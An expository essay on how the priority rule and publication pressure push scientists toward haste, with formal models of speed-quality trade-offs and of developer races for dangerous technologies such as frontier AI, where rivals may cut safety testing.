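# Priority races and publication pressure as causes of risk-taking in science, and the comparison with AI release races

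## How science rewards being first, and what haste can damage

In science, credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first, a convention that sociologists and philosophers call the priority rule. Scientists enforce it themselves when they cite a paper, name an effect after someone or award a prize. A team that reaches the same result a month later usually receives less credit, however good its work. Teams competing to publish the same result first are in a priority race, and scientists say that the losing team has been scooped.

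Rewarding speed might lead scientists to take more risks with the reliability of their results and the safety of people in and around the laboratory. Scientists have kept this reward for more than three centuries, and understanding what it is for and why they have kept it helps in judging whether it has this effect.

### Why scientists fight over who was first

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). A scientist's job is to add to knowledge, so scientists value originality in one another's work above almost anything else. A discoverer cannot sell a law of nature but, in return for giving it away, gets recognition from colleagues who are competent to judge it. Being recognized as first proves that the discoverer has done the job.

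The most famous dispute was between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over who invented calculus first. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1970) reports that Newton's manuscripts contain at least twelve versions of a defence of his priority. It also describes how Newton, as president of the Royal Society, appointed a committee to judge the dispute, packed it with his supporters, directed its work, and anonymously wrote the preface to its second published report. The preface included a legal maxim that nobody is a proper witness in his own cause.

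Many reviewers of *The Double Helix*, James Watson's 1968 memoir of the race to find the structure of DNA, saw his open ambition as a symptom of modern, crowded, grant-funded science. Merton answered them with older cases. When lightning killed the physicist Richmann in eighteenth-century Russia, the Academy of Sciences cancelled its general meeting. Mikhail Lomonosov asked to read his paper on electricity anyway, in case it lost its novelty, and the Academy's president arranged a special session. Norbert Wiener, competing with the French mathematician Bouligand in potential theory, sent a note for publication one day after Bouligand had lodged the same results with the French Academy in a sealed envelope.

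Such collisions are common. Merton (1963), *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, calls them "multiples" and says the historical record holds thousands. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had already listed some 150 in 1922. The usual explanation is that scientists in a field read the same papers, use the same instruments and hear about the same open problems. Once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on a question, an answer becomes nearly inevitable, and more than one person may well reach it. Each discoverer knows that their own work was independent but cannot easily check that the other's was, so one side hints at plagiarism, friends and compatriots join in, and the other side returns the charge.

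Merton and Elinor Barber closely examined 264 cases in which scientists had independently made the same discovery. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92 per cent led to a strenuous dispute. The share fell to 72 per cent in the eighteenth century, stayed about the same in the early nineteenth, then fell to 59 per cent in the later nineteenth century and 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth. Merton thought that scientists had grown used to the idea that somebody else was probably working on the same problem, which made it easier to believe that a rival had reached the same result honestly. The figures don't measure how hard scientists were racing, however, and expecting rivals gives a scientist more reason to hurry.

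Merton thought vanity was too shallow an explanation for priority disputes, because one scientist after another gets into them, including retiring men such as Henry Cavendish and James Watt, who seldom pressed a claim in the rest of their lives. Colleagues with nothing to gain also argue indignantly for someone else's priority while the discoverer stays out of it. Merton inferred that they were defending the norm that scientists must acknowledge whose work they build on. But he also described group and national loyalty as fuel for these fights, so some of these colleagues may have been defending a friend or compatriot instead. If scientists chase priority because of what they reward in each other, and not just out of vanity, changing the reward should change how they behave.

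Scientific journals have rewarded speed from the start. Many seventeenth-century investigators kept their results secret for fear of theft, and Robert Boyle complained of "philosophical robbery". Henry Oldenburg, the first editor of the *Philosophical Transactions*, offered them quick printing, which protected a claim by putting a public date on it, so the fear of theft became a reason to publish. This also left scientists with conflicting instructions, as Merton noted, to share new knowledge as soon as possible and not to rush into print.

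### Darwin's complaint about hasty naming

While classifying barnacles, Charles Darwin saw the damage done by rushing to name species. By custom, the name of the person who first described a species was permanently attached to the species' name, however poor the description. Darwin called this "a direct premium to hasty work, to naming instead of describing" in a letter to the botanist J. D. Hooker on 6 October 1848. On 29 January 1849, he wrote to Hugh Edwin Strickland that he had come to think the custom was the greatest curse on natural history. Every genus of barnacle had half a dozen names, he wrote, and not one species had a careful description. In his next letter to Strickland, on 4 February, he added that no naturalist had ever taken the trouble to open a shell and describe the animal scientifically. He could hardly identify the common British species from the published plates, and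 assigning the old names was little better than guesswork.

The damage here was poor-quality work, which burdened the next person to study the group. Darwin noted that mineralogists did not append their names to new minerals. He had found no craze for naming things in their field, and people took up the subject only if they meant to work it out. But he had also told Hooker that botany, which had the same custom as zoology, had suffered less because the distinguishing characters of plants are more obscure. So the reward cannot have been the whole cause, and it did most harm where superficial work was easy to do and could pass for thorough work.

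Strickland, a zoologist who had helped draw up the British rules for naming animals, replied on 31 January 1849. He separated the rule that the oldest name wins from the practice of appending the describer's name, which Darwin had mixed together in his irritation. He defended the rule, arguing that naturalists working apart can agree on a date of publication because it is a fact, whereas the merit of a description is a matter of opinion. If the right to name a species went to the best describer, every improvement would set off a new scramble for the honour. He largely gave way on the appended names, writing that it had never occurred to him that the practice might reward careless work, but that this seemed highly probable. He still wanted to keep those names for identification, and to shame the worst offenders by having a committee rank recent works in order of merit.

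Strickland had identified a lasting difficulty. Anyone can check who published first, but judging who was careful takes expertise and time, and the experts may disagree.

### What the rule is good for

Economists have made the strongest case for rewarding priority. Knowledge is a public good because, once it is disclosed, anyone can use it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. This makes it hard to sell and gives researchers who could profit from a finding a reason to keep it secret. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, examined how well priority fits with a norm of disclosure. The two fit closely because scientists can get credit only by publishing. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, made reputation the centre of a broader theory. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) restated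 the argument as a contrast between science, where knowledge is treated as a public good, and technology, where private parties seek income from their findings.

Rewarding results is also attractive because outsiders cannot easily see how hard a researcher is working. A wage for hours at the bench would go to idle and diligent researchers alike, whereas credit goes only to those who find something.

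The priority rule gives even a close runner-up very little. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, proposed that this spreads researchers efficiently across rival approaches when a second success adds little for society. In an invented example of how this can work, two laboratories want to make the same vaccine. Approach A has a 60 per cent chance of working and approach B an independent 50 per cent chance. Laboratories that share an approach succeed or fail together.

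If every success earned full credit, both laboratories would choose A, and the chance of a vaccine would be 0.6. Under the priority rule, two laboratories on A have an even chance of finishing first, so each can expect 0.3 of the credit. A laboratory that switches to B takes all the credit when B works and A fails (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), and half of it on average when both work (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15). Its expected share is 0.35, which is more than 0.3, so one of the two will switch, and the chance of a vaccine rises to 0.8.

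The argument depends on the second success being nearly worthless, which is reasonable for a vaccine that plainly works but much less so for a result that might be wrong. According to Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, scientists establish priority only when others replicate the discovery and affirm its importance. On that view, a runner-up who independently reaches the same answer provides a check that the winner needed anyway, and which is more valuable the more hastily the winner worked.

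### Rivals, publication lists and deadlines

Credit now also decides who can continue doing science. The committees that fill posts and award grants cannot repeat a candidate's experiments, so they look at the candidate's publications, the journals that accepted them and how often others cite them. Scientists with weak publication records have more trouble winning grants, which pay for the staff and equipment they need to produce more papers. Losing a race reduces a team's credit but does not eliminate it. In a study of protein-structure research that Kellogg Insight (2025) described, the second team received roughly four-fifths as many citations as the first.

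*Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand*, a 2012 Scientific American column, acknowledged the benefits of the priority rule but blamed it for secrecy, sloppy practice and dishonesty. It cited record-low success rates for grant applicants to the US National Institutes of Health and a steep rise in retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers. But the column conflated the race to be first with competition for grants. Scarce grants would put pressure on scientists even if no two of them worked on the same problem.

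In a priority race, the pressure comes from a rival team, known or suspected, and would ease if the rival gave up or agreed to publish jointly. Wiener faced this kind of pressure. Publication pressure is the need researchers feel to publish often or prominently to win posts, promotion and grants, and it requires no rival. The species-namers who annoyed Darwin were responding to a similar, earlier pressure, since they gained credit for every name they coined. Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a set date, such as the end of a grant or the launch of a spacecraft, and a team alone in its field can feel it just as strongly.

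One laboratory may face all of these in the same month, which makes them hard to tell apart afterwards, but they have different remedies. According to Springer Nature Communities' *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, *eLife* and the PLOS journals began to offer scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper because a rival published the same result shortly before. This makes losing a race less damaging, but it doesn't help a researcher whose contract is about to end.

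### What haste can damage

A researcher short of time may cut corners by skipping or shortening a step they know good practice requires. Leaving out a control experiment or a repeat measurement lowers the quality of the result, but readers can discount the finding if the paper discloses the gap. If the paper instead describes a control that nobody ran, or omits the run that failed, the reporting is dishonest and readers have no warning.

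Haste can also lead researchers to skip safety steps, such as training a new worker, testing a containment system or waiting for the results of an animal study before treating a patient. Skipping these steps is risk acceptance, which means proceeding with a known or unexamined chance of harm. Some of that harm may reach the researchers, who at least stand to share in the credit, but some is harm to others, such as patients, technicians or neighbours, who gain nothing from the laboratory's finishing first. Later work cannot undo an infection in the way that Darwin's corrected a bad description of a barnacle.

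Cutting corners on research quality and on safety also saves different amounts of time. Skipping a replication might put a team several weeks ahead of its rival, while skipping protective equipment might save a few minutes a day. A scientist under pressure could rationally skip the replication but always wear the equipment. Evidence that competition lowers the quality of results is therefore only weak evidence that it leads to injuries, even if haste causes both.

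The fear is that competition produces haste, haste leads people to skip precautions, and skipping them leads to harm. But none of these steps is inevitable. A team with a rival may hire more staff or work longer hours, and finish sooner with every check in place. A hurried team may drop only unnecessary work, such as another round of polishing the figures. And skipping a precaution usually does no harm, which helps explain why people who have skipped one skip it again.

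Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now compete in a release race, each trying to release a more capable model before its rivals. Safety testing takes time, and if a developer cuts it short, much of the resulting harm could fall on people who don't share in the reward for finishing first.

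## Models of the choice between speed and quality

A scientist with a promising result and a possible rival has to decide when to stop working and publish. More work improves the result but gives the rival more time to publish first. Several researchers have modeled this choice mathematically. Their models can show what would follow if scientists wanted credit and knew the odds, and where the haste should be worst, but not whether scientists actually rush. The models discussed here concern the quality of research, not safety.

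### A race between two teams

The economists Hill and Stein (2025) built the model in *Race to the Bottom* with structural biology in mind. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In the model, two equally able teams have the same idea, work on it separately and get credit only when they publish.

Each team first decides how much to invest in getting the project started. This investment, I, might be time spent writing a grant proposal or trying to grow a protein crystal, which biologists usually need to determine the protein's shape. The probability that the project starts, g(I), rises with investment, but with diminishing returns. A team whose project starts then chooses how long to work on it, m, before publishing.

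The quality of the result, Q(m), rises with working time, m, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a maximum of 1. A project's potential, P, is what it would be worth if done perfectly. P is higher for a protein that matters to drug developers than for an obscure one. The finished paper is worth P × Q(m). Teams prefer to get credit sooner, so they discount it at a rate r. At r = 0.05, credit a year away is worth about 5 per cent less than credit today.

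The team that publishes first gets a larger share of this value than the runner-up. Hill and Stein allow the runner-up any positive share up to the winner's, whereas theorists have often assumed that the runner-up gets nothing. Here s is the runner-up's share when the winner's share is 1.

The two teams work in secret. Each knows how likely it was that the other managed to start, but not whether it did. Each thinks the other's start date is equally likely to fall anywhere from D years before its own to D years after. Neither team can tell whether it is ahead or behind, so neither can decide to relax or give up based on its position in the race.

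A team that has started therefore chooses m to maximize

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [w + (1 − w)s]

where w is its chance of finishing first. Working longer raises Q(m), but it delays the credit and lowers w. When the team decides how much to invest at the outset, it multiplies this expected reward by g(I), its chance of getting started, and subtracts I.

In their appendix, Hill and Stein prove that the model has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which both teams make the same choices and neither could do better by changing its plan alone. The proof needs D to be large enough, because if the teams were sure to start almost together, each would try to finish just ahead of the other until both were publishing nearly worthless work. A team would then do better to take its time and hope that the rival had never started.

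### The example in numbers

If a rival is certain to have entered, both teams stop when

Q′/Q = r + (1/2D) × (1 − s)/(s + (1 − s)/2)

The left side is the rate at which further work improves the paper, as a proportion of its current quality. The right side is the loss from waiting, which combines ordinary impatience, r, with the danger of losing the race. With D = 1, another month of work lowers a team's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points. That drop matters more when 1 − s, the gap between winning and losing, is larger relative to the team's expected share.

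As an example, let Q = 1 − e^(−m), so that the first year of work achieves 63 per cent of the potential and the second adds another 23. This function is easy to solve but is not based on any laboratory's records. Let r = 0.05 and D = 1. A team working alone stops when its paper is improving by only 5 per cent a year, which happens after about three years. If a rival is certain and the runner-up gets nothing, the loss from waiting rises to 105 per cent a year, and both teams stop after eight months. If the runner-up gets 0.8 of the winner's credit, the loss is about 16 per cent a year, and they work for nearly two years.

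| Situation | Working time (years) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| Rival certain, runner-up's share 0.8 | 1.98 | 0.86 |
| Rival certain, runner-up's share 0.4 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| Rival certain, runner-up's share 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| One-in-two chance of a rival, runner-up's share 0 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| One-in-ten chance of a rival, runner-up's share 0 | 2.37 | 0.91 |

Both teams would gain from slowing down together. When a rival is certain and the runner-up gets nothing, each team can expect a reward of 0.24 (taking P as 1). If both worked for three years, each could expect 0.41, because the chance of winning would still be one in two and the paper would be much better. But then either team could finish a year early, be sure of winning, and collect 0.79. Neither can trust the other not to do this, so both rush, even if neither is dishonest or careless by temperament.

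A planner who cared about the finished knowledge and not about who produced it would choose the same three years as a team working alone, so in this model all of the shortening is a loss to science. This conclusion assumes that the second team's result has no value, even as a check on the first. Competition also has a benefit in the model, because if two teams each have an even chance of getting started, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will.

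The results in the table depend heavily on the runner-up's share, and 0.8 is close to what second teams in protein research received in citations. But teams act on what they expect to receive, and Hill told Kellogg Insight that scientists think the costs of losing "are catastrophic when they're probably not". If both teams expected the runner-up to get only 0.4, they would stop after little more than a year, at a quality of 0.68 instead of 0.86, and they would be rushing partly because of a mistake. Citations are only part of the credit, though, so a scientist who fears missing out on a post or a prize may be less mistaken than the citation figures suggest.

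### Why the most important projects come out the most rushed

One might expect scientists to take the most care over the most important questions. Hill and Stein predict the opposite, and they do so in three propositions:

1. When a rival is more likely to have entered, teams spend less time on the project and its quality falls.
2. Projects with more potential attract more investment, so a rival is more likely to have entered.
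3. Projects with more potential therefore get less time and come out at lower quality.

Teams hurry on important projects because those projects attract rivals, not because of the importance itself. A project's potential, P, doesn't appear in the stopping rule because doubling it doubles both what the team would lose by coming second and what it would gain from another month of polishing. In the table, a project with a one-in-ten chance of a rival gets more than two years of work, while one that is certain to have a rival gets eight months.

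The argument for the second proposition is by contradiction. Suppose teams invested no more in an important project than in a minor one. A team working on the important project would then be no more likely to have a rival, so it could spend at least as long on the project and do it at least as well. But a more important project done at least as well, with no more competition, is worth more, so each team would want to invest more in it, which contradicts the assumption.

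Quality here means the share of its potential that a project achieves, so a more important project can produce a more valuable paper even if its quality is lower. The difference in value may be small. Suppose a famous protein has a potential of 2 and is certain to attract a rival, while an obscure one has a potential of 1 and a one in ten chance of a rival. The first paper on the famous protein is then worth 0.98, and the first paper on the obscure one 0.91. Nearly all of the famous protein's extra potential is left for later work.

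The weakest assumption in Hill and Stein's model is probably that a team can finish sooner only by cutting its work short. Real teams can also add staff or hours, so an important project might attract enough extra effort to be done both quickly and well. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Hill and Stein tested their predictions on records of protein structures.

### When ideas arrive more often

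The choice of how long to work in Hill and Stein's model resembles the choice in an earlier model, from *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017). Two researchers each have a breakthrough at a random date, keep it secret, and decide how long to develop it before going public. Whoever goes public second gets nothing. Darwin was in this position with natural selection. As Bobtcheff and colleagues recount, he learned of a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace in 1856 and was torn between completing a full account of his theory and quickly publishing a short one. When Wallace sent him a second parcel in 1858, Darwin saw that he could lose priority and decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

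Unlike Hill and Stein, Bobtcheff and colleagues let the research environment change over time. If researchers get better at having ideas, each has more reason to fear that someone else has had the same one, so they publish sooner and later ideas are less developed when published. Progress can therefore lower the quality of published work. But if researchers get better at developing their ideas, they gain more from each month of waiting, so they wait longer.

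Improving technology, such as better instruments, may let a researcher spend less time on an idea than a predecessor did and still produce better work. A fall in working times over the decades therefore wouldn't prove that quality had fallen, and a fair test has to measure quality directly. Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that when two rivals differ in ability, the more able one always lets an idea mature for longer. Their model doesn't include the decision about which projects to enter, so it can't explain why important problems would attract the most researchers.

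### Habits that spread by imitation

The teams in these races calculate the best time to stop, but real scientists may never have done so and may simply do what their supervisors did. In *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019) showed that priority could lower quality even without such calculation. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. They presented the work at a conference in 2019 and published it in full in 2021.

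Each simulated scientist investigates a series of questions and has a habitual sample size, the number of observations collected before publishing. Scientists working on the same question compete to be the first to get a statistically significant result. Each new generation copies the habits of the previous one, and the scientists who earned the most credit are copied most. Over many generations, the habits that earn the most credit become common, as useful traits do under natural selection, whether or not anyone understands why they succeed.

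*The natural selection of bad science* presented an earlier model with this kind of inheritance. Its laboratories compete for prestige and jobs on the number of their publications, and the successful ones have more offspring that inherit their methods. Careful effort prevents false positives but takes time, so it reduces a laboratory's output. This model includes publication pressure but not a race for priority, which Tiokhin and colleagues added.

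Larger samples give a study more statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose two groups of people differ by half a standard deviation, which statisticians call a medium-sized effect. A study with 64 people in each group has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, while a study with 20 in each group has about a 34 per cent chance. Positive results from small studies are also less likely to be true. If one in ten tested ideas is true, and 5 per cent of the tests of false ideas give a positive result by chance, then about 64 per cent of the positive results from the larger studies are true, compared with about 43 per cent from the smaller ones.

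A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than the simulation, shows the pressure towards small samples most clearly. One scientist always studies 20 pairs of people and another always studies 64. Each needs 40 days to set up a study and can then observe one pair a day. The effects they look for are real, and a positive result earns one unit of credit while a negative result earns nothing. On each day of a study, including setup, a rival has a 1 per cent chance of publishing the same result, and the scientist finds out only on finishing. The table gives the credit each earns in 1,000 working days.

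| Situation | 20 pairs | 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Rivals, runner-up gets nothing | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Rivals, runner-up gets half | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Rivals, runner-up gets nothing, 80 days to set up | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Rivals, runner-up gets nothing, negative results earn full credit | 9.1 | 3.4 |

Without rivals, the careful scientist earns more and would have more imitators. With rivals, the scientist who runs the smaller study comes out ahead, even though neither scientist's abilities or intentions have changed. The large study takes 104 days and the small one 60, so rivals have much more time to beat the large study. According to Tiokhin's own account, published by Springer Nature Communities, rewarding priority in the full simulation led the population to smaller samples and less reliable research, and more intense competition made this worse.

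### What the simulation implies for remedies

Tiokhin and colleagues simulated several changes to the rules. One of them, scoop protection, increased the reward for a result that someone else had already published, and this led to larger samples. Raising the runner-up's share works in the same direction in Hill and Stein's race model, although the two models have little else in common. But Tiokhin said in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* that scoop protection was "no panacea" and would not be enough to make science reliable. Small studies are still quicker, and a scientist who runs more of them can still publish more.

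Scientists in the simulation also collected larger samples when studies took longer to set up, because set-up time slows a scientist most when they run many small studies. In the table, doubling the set-up time to 80 days is just enough to make the larger study the better choice again. Springer Nature Communities gives the example of pre-registration, in which scientists file a plan for a study before collecting the data. Its supporters usually value it because it stops researchers from changing their analysis once they have seen the results, but in this simulation it helps because it adds work to the start of each study. By the same reasoning, reforms meant to make science more efficient, such as faster decisions by journals, could do harm by making it easier to benefit from running many small studies.

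Tiokhin and colleagues were surprised to find that larger rewards for negative results made samples smaller in their simulation. A tiny study usually finds nothing, and if that result is well rewarded, scientists have little reason to do a bigger study. The last row of the table shows an extreme case. The effect comes from assuming that the credit for a paper doesn't depend on the power of the study behind it. Many reformers want journals to publish negative results more readily, so that the literature doesn't consist only of successes. The assumption wouldn't hold for a journal that accepted negative results only from large studies, so the simulation is evidence against rewarding them without a check on quality.

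A reviewer for *PLOS Biology* objected that "None of the results surprise, given how the ABM was constructed". This is fair for the central result, because samples will shrink if large ones take longer, delay reduces credit and statistical power earns no extra reward. A reviewer for *Nature Human Behaviour* nonetheless thought the paper made several new points. The finding on negative results supports that view, since the modellers hadn't expected it. According to Tiokhin, none of the reviewers checked the code, so the team hired outsiders to do it.

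Heesen (2018) is less hopeful about reform. *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable* uses a rational-choice model to find conditions under which scientists have reason to favour speed and impact over reproducibility (whether others get the same result when they repeat the work). Heesen argues that these conditions plausibly hold across much of research and that current remedies won't fully solve the problem. This is compatible with the simulation, in which scoop protection and start-up costs weakened the effect of competition but left the reward for being first in place.

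### A different meaning of risk

Competition can also change which projects scientists choose. In this context, "risk" means the chance that a project fails. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) models scientists who compete for a limited number of prizes, such as faculty jobs or places in an elite journal. Each chooses a project with some probability of success, and projects that are less likely to succeed are worth more if they do. A safe project seldom wins a prize when there are many competitors, so competition pushes scientists towards riskier projects. In a very large contest with one prize for every four scientists, each picks a project with a one-in-four chance of success.

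Established scientists can stay out of such a contest and publish in an ordinary journal. Suppose the elite journal has room for a quarter of them. If a paper there is worth twice as much as one elsewhere, half of the scientists compete, with projects that have a 50% chance of success, and the rest publish in ordinary journals. If it is worth five times as much, all of them compete, and their projects have a 25% chance. A larger reward attracts more competitors, and the added competition leads each of them to choose a riskier project.

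Gross and Bergstrom think this may be good for science, since other incentives make researchers too cautious. The risk in their model is that a project fails and its author has nothing to show for it. The scientists in the model don't race against a clock, and a bold project need not be careless or dangerous. So the finding isn't evidence that scientists will go ahead despite a chance of harm, though the paper's title could easily suggest that it is.

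### Who bears the cost of haste

In all the models of haste, scientists who rush lose some of their own reward. Hill and Stein's teams earn credit in proportion to quality, so each month they cut reduces the credit their paper can earn. This is why even a team that would get nothing for second place works for eight months instead of publishing on the first day. In Tiokhin's simulation, a scientist with a very small sample seldom detects anything, and so earns little when rewards for negative results are low. In these models, unreliable papers may waste other researchers' time, but they don't harm bystanders.

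In one example from *Researcher's Dilemma*, a drug company with a promising molecule must decide how many tests to run before it applies for approval. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that more tests make the drug safer and more effective, and so make the application more likely to succeed, but also give a competitor time to reach the market first. The company therefore has a selfish reason to test, but the model doesn't include patients' injuries among its costs. If the company could skip a test without hurting its application, the only effect on its expected reward would come from the time saved.

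## Models of races that endanger other people

When a laboratory lets a pathogen escape or a company releases a dangerous product, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the race. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have built models in which haste can cause such a disaster. These models concern safety, not the quality of research. Like the models of scientific credit, they can't show how real racers behave.

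### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that several later models extend or dispute. It was written about the race to build the first powerful AI, but it fits any technology with a large reward for finishing first. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

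A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its technology works, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Every team gets 0 in a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, and it could then expect a reward of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's technology works times what that success is worth to the loser. So it stays behind as long as

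s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1, which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. Any more caution would let the other team overtake profitably, and any less would add danger without improving the leader's position.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain complete safety if enmity is 0.2, but only a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4. If enmity is 1, it can maintain only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

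At an enmity of 0.4, the leading team has an expected payoff of 0.5 and the trailing team 0.3. If both took every precaution, these payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6. But the trailing team could then cut its safety to just below 0.8, win, and raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. The teams, like the two laboratories that would both gain from slowing down, cannot rely on each other's restraint.

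### Enmity and the runner-up's share

The losing team gets 1 − e when the winner succeeds, where e is enmity, so high enmity plays the same role as a small runner-up's share in models of scientific credit. An enmity of 0.2 corresponds to a runner-up's share of 0.8, and an enmity of 1 to a race in which the runner-up gets nothing. In both kinds of model, the racers take more care when the difference between winning and losing is smaller.

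Scientific priority races differ from races for a dangerous technology in how the loser's payoff depends on the winner's work. A scooped scientist earns credit for their own paper whether or not the winner's paper was any good. In a race for a dangerous technology, the loser benefits only if the winner's technology works, so even a team that is sure to lose has a reason to want the winner to be careful.

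Enmity also includes things that a journal or prize committee cannot divide among competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because two states are already hostile, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. They doubt that the United States would have accepted the same risks in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany.

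### Knowing how far the rival has got

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. It gives the chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams are.

| What the teams know | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 0% |
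| Only their own capability | 12% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 10% | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so the cut mostly adds danger. Two teams that know they are level also know that almost any cut would decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When enmity is low, the leader cuts safety only if the teams are very close, so knowing both capabilities is slightly safer in the low-enmity column than knowing one.

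These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck through a parameter they call decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. For two otherwise equal teams, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and 73 per cent when it is 10. Cutting corners helps a team much less when decisiveness is 1, so both teams are safer. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model reproduces the d/e result.

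In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when decisiveness was above about 6, the race was more dangerous if teams knew each other's capabilities than if each knew only its own. Below that level, knowing both made the race safer, because a team that could see it was far behind had little reason to gamble. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built up its arsenal, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The example shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race, but the danger in this case came from building more weapons rather than from skipping safety tests.

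The teams in Armstrong's model also choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Each can hold back, expecting the other to do the same, and start racing again if it doesn't. If a firm can hide its latest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. Openness is therefore more useful when racers can still adjust their speed.

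### When safety research makes racers bolder

Making a technology safer may encourage people to use it sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

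In one example of what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation, enmity is 0.3 and research reduces the chance of disaster from each use of the most powerful version from 21 per cent to 16 per cent. Both states can refrain from using it at 21 per cent, but at 16 per cent they use it at every stage of the race, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster.

Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements reduce the danger. At higher enmity, the states are willing to use that version even when it is riskier, so an improvement is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to help. Safety improvements can therefore increase the danger only if the states were cautious to begin with. This result is an argument for large safety improvements over small ones, or for making the weaker version more attractive, but not against safety research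 in general.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares devoting more computing power to safety with slowing down. It models three AI companies that divide their computing power between serving customers, making their AI systems more capable and making them safer. If the companies race, they pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, reduces that chance to 54 per cent. A common limit on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent, because safety researchers have much longer to learn.

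Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. So the figures are useful for comparing remedies within that scenario, not for estimating how dangerous AI development is. In the model, if the companies published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common limit. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

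### Does each extra rival make the race worse?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams usually raises the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the gap between the best and second-best teams tends to shrink as more teams join. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about every player after the second. Each player in this model chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but the most reckless player's choice determines the chance of a catastrophe for all. A sole developer has nobody to beat and so no reason to take the risk, while two players each have a strong reason to loosen their restrictions. With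 ten players, each has less reason to do so, because a small gain in strength is less likely to win the contest and a catastrophe is just as fatal to the player who causes it.

In Polborn's numerical example, the players value winning only a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, but a small advantage in strength greatly improves a player's chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is 42 per cent with two players, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium, in which the players coordinate on as much restraint as self-interest allows. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because a player who is careful while another is reckless loses strength without making anyone safer.

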